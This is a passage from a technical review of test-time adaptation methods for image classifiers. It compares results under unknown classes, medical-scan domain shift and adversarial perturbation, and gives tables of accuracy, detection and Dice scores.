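On Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues regard only T3A and test-time training as giving consistent gains, because the gains from Tent and SHOT depended on impractical use of labels. They also tested coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the class. The best method reduced the error from 85.6% to 67.1%, which is still worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes.

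MEMO's error of 0.1% is hard to believe. Its error on corrupted images was 38.1% when the images were in random order but 12.7% when they were sorted by class, although order should not affect a method that treats each image separately. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low error to MEMO's focus on individual images. A more likely explanation is that they used labels to choose the number of steps for each batch. If a batch contains mostly dogs, the steps that push every prediction towards "dog" will look like the best choice.

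### Known and unknown classes together

When some images come from unknown classes, meaning classes the model wasn't trained on, the model has to reject those images and classify the rest. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) measured both abilities, usually with equal numbers of images from known and unknown classes in each batch. For the unknown classes, it added corrupted house numbers to CIFAR-10-C and corrupted objects from outside ImageNet's classes to ImageNet-C.

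The detection score below is the chance that a random image from a known class gets higher confidence than a random image from an unknown class, so guessing scores 50%. SoTTA, OSTTA and UniEnt are designed for streams with unknown classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy on known classes | CIFAR-10-C: detection | ImageNet-C: accuracy on known classes | ImageNet-C: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
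| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 18.2% | 43.5% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 5.6% | 42.7% |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.1% | 83.0% | 7.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 26.3% | 41.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 3.9% | 47.1% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 35.5% | 50.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent classified known objects better but became worse at recognising unknown ones. Measuring only accuracy on known classes would not show that decline. On ImageNet-C, where the model was not reset between corruptions, Tent's accuracy was only 9.6% even without unknown classes. Adding unknown classes lowered accuracy further, and no method detected them better than guessing.

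UniEnt sorts images into likely known and likely unknown, then lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on the first group and raises it on the second. On CIFAR-10-C, with a threshold chosen to balance rejecting unknown images and classifying known ones, it rejected 89.5% of unknown images and correctly classified 65.2% of known ones, compared with 59.8% and 70.2% for Tent. SAR's entropy filter rejected only 9% of unknown images, so a filter that stabilises learning does not necessarily detect unfamiliar objects.

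Li and Shelhamer also tried a simpler change to the outputs. The usual softmax function makes the class probabilities add up to 1, so some class must look probable. A sigmoid gives each class its own probability, and all of them can be low:

$$p_i^{\text{softmax}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad p_i^{\text{sigmoid}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

If a model outputs logits of −1, −3 and −3 for an image of a zebra, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 79%, while a sigmoid gives it 27%. Switching from softmax to a sigmoid requires retraining only the final layer. On CIFAR-10-C, the switch raised Tent's detection score by 13 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

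Images from unknown classes do more harm under batch normalisation because they affect the means and variances used for the whole batch. As the proportion of these images in each batch rose from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy on known ImageNet-C classes fell from 29.6% to 18.4% with a batch-normalised ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately, accuracy stayed between 53% and 56%.

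The ranking of methods depends on the shift. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, SoTTA had the best detection score, at 78.0%, while UniEnt scored 39.2%. *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (Sreenivas and Biswas, 2024) proposes a method that adapts to one image at a time and reports better separation of known and unknown classes in its own tests.

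### Medical images from other hospitals

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) goes outside the usual benchmarks to test 20 methods under domain change in seven types of medical scan. The task is segmentation, in which a model marks every pixel that belongs to an organ, tumour or other structure. For each type of scan, the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another with different equipment or patients.

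The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the true one $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If both regions cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 0.8. The next table includes SFDA-FSM, which changes an image's low frequencies so that it looks more like the training images overall, while preserving edges. The MRI scores are averages over three tumour regions.

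| Images | No adaptation | Tent | SFDA-FSM | Methods that improved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 0.594 | 0.648 | 0.627 | 18 |
| Liver, CT | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.778 | 20 |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.833 | 19 |
| Retina | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 16 |
| Colon tissue under a microscope | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 | 6 |
| Skin lesions | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 | 9 |
| Lungs, X-ray | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 18 |

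Most methods improved scores where the unadapted model did badly, but more than half lowered scores on skin lesions and colon tissue. Yu and colleagues write that each of their four groups of methods beat the unadapted model on average, but in their results for colon tissue, three of the four groups did worse than it.

Overlap can also improve while boundaries get worse. On liver scans, Tent raised the Dice score, which measures overlap, but a measure of the distance between the predicted and true boundaries rose from 13.9 to 23.1. Such boundary errors could matter to a surgeon planning an operation. The liver test used only 20 scans, so its exact rankings are uncertain.

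SFDA-FSM's ultrasound score is surprisingly high, because the unadapted model scored only 0.722 on images from its own training source. The two scores come from different images, so the result is possible, but an independent team should repeat the test.

### Does adversarial training help with natural shifts?

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training helps with corrupted images. In Balaji and colleagues' experiments, it barely changed accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lowered it on ImageNet. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports large drops in accuracy, especially under fog and contrast changes, but cites two earlier studies that found gains on smaller images.

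The amount of adversarial training probably explains part of the disagreement. Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer gained more than five points on ImageNet-C when they blended in only 10% of its adversarial token. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also tunes the perturbation size, trying values from 0.1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Some later comparisons can't resolve the disagreement because they include no normally trained network. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, compares adversarially trained models only with one another.

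Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy when image style changes. In Koziak and Guo's tests on PACS, the adversarially trained network was 22 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unattacked images.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 706 robust models still resist attack after a natural shift, by attacking images that were already corrupted or came from different sources. Under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, robust accuracy averaged 18 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 27 points lower on ImageNet than it did on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, fog lowered it by 30 points and contrast changes by 32. Robust accuracy measured in clear conditions can therefore greatly overstate how well a model resists attack in fog.

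Their comparison includes Bai and colleagues' adaptive smoothing, which mixes an accurate model with a robust one. It also includes a single robust network the same size as the mixture's robust part.

| Model | Clean accuracy: ordinary / shifted images | Robust accuracy: ordinary / shifted images | Robust accuracy: unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single robust network | 93.2% / 76.0% | 70.7% / 44.4% | 35.8% |
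| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2% / 79.0% | 69.5% / 43.3% | 46.7% |

The mixture kept its advantage on unattacked images under shift and lost about one point of robustness. Its 11-point lead against unfamiliar attacks, such as changes of colour or larger perturbations, is less certain because those attacks were a standard set, and an attack designed to fool the mixing network might reduce it.

### Does adaptation help against attacks?

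In the most direct test of test-time adaptation against adversarial attacks, Koziak and Guo attacked every PACS image and found that Tent was about ten points less accurate than the unadapted model, probably because minimizing entropy reinforces confident mistakes. They prepared the attacks on a separate model, so an attacker with access to the adapting model could probably lower its accuracy further.

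Re-estimating the batch-norm statistics of an adversarially trained network looks fairly safe, and it might make the network robust to both attacks and corruptions. Zhang and colleagues' dual-BN network, in its robust mode, kept its accuracy under AutoAttack when they recomputed its statistics on clean images. Wu and colleagues found that new statistics improved a robust network's accuracy on corrupted images. However, neither study tested the two together by attacking corrupted images after adaptation.

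None of the studies discussed so far measured an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy before and after Tent's updates. The updates would probably lower it, because they change the scales and offsets, which accounted for most of the difference between the robust and clean modes in Zhang and colleagues' network, and Tent's loss function has no term that rewards robustness. An operator could check by freezing a copy of the adapted model and running AutoAttack on labelled images.

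Other combinations also lack a direct test, including the original OAT and FLOAT networks under corruption, and mixed classifiers with unknown classes.

### Coverage by method

In the table below, "gain" and "failure" are measured against the same model without the method or, for mixed classifiers, against the robust model alone. "Mixed" means that results differed between tests or measures. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed above tested the combination, though others may have. The gains for conditional networks on corruption and domain change come only from the transformer with two tokens. The gains for mixed classifiers come from a single average over both kinds of shift. The table omits reasoning effort and written policies because the studies of language models mainly tested attacks, with mixed results.

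| Method | Corruption | Change of domain | Class frequencies | Misleading correlations | Unknown classes | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics | Gain | Mixed | Failure | Failure | Untested | Almost no change in one test on a robust network |
| Tent | Mixed: collapses on long streams | Mixed | Failure | Mixed | Mixed | Failure |
| UniEnt | Gain | Failure in detection | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
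| Test-time training | Gain | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| MEMO with resets | Gain | Mixed | Gain, but doubtful | Failure | Untested | Untested |
| Prompt tuning | Untested | Gain | Untested | Untested | Failure | Mixed |
| Conditional adversarial training | Gain | Gain | Untested | Untested | Untested | Gain |
| Mixed classifiers | Gain | Gain | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed: slight loss against familiar attacks, gain against unfamiliar ones |
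| Averaged weights | Gain | Gain | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed |
| Deep ensembles | Gain | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failure |
| Diffusion clean-up | Gain | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed |
| Other test-time defences | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed |
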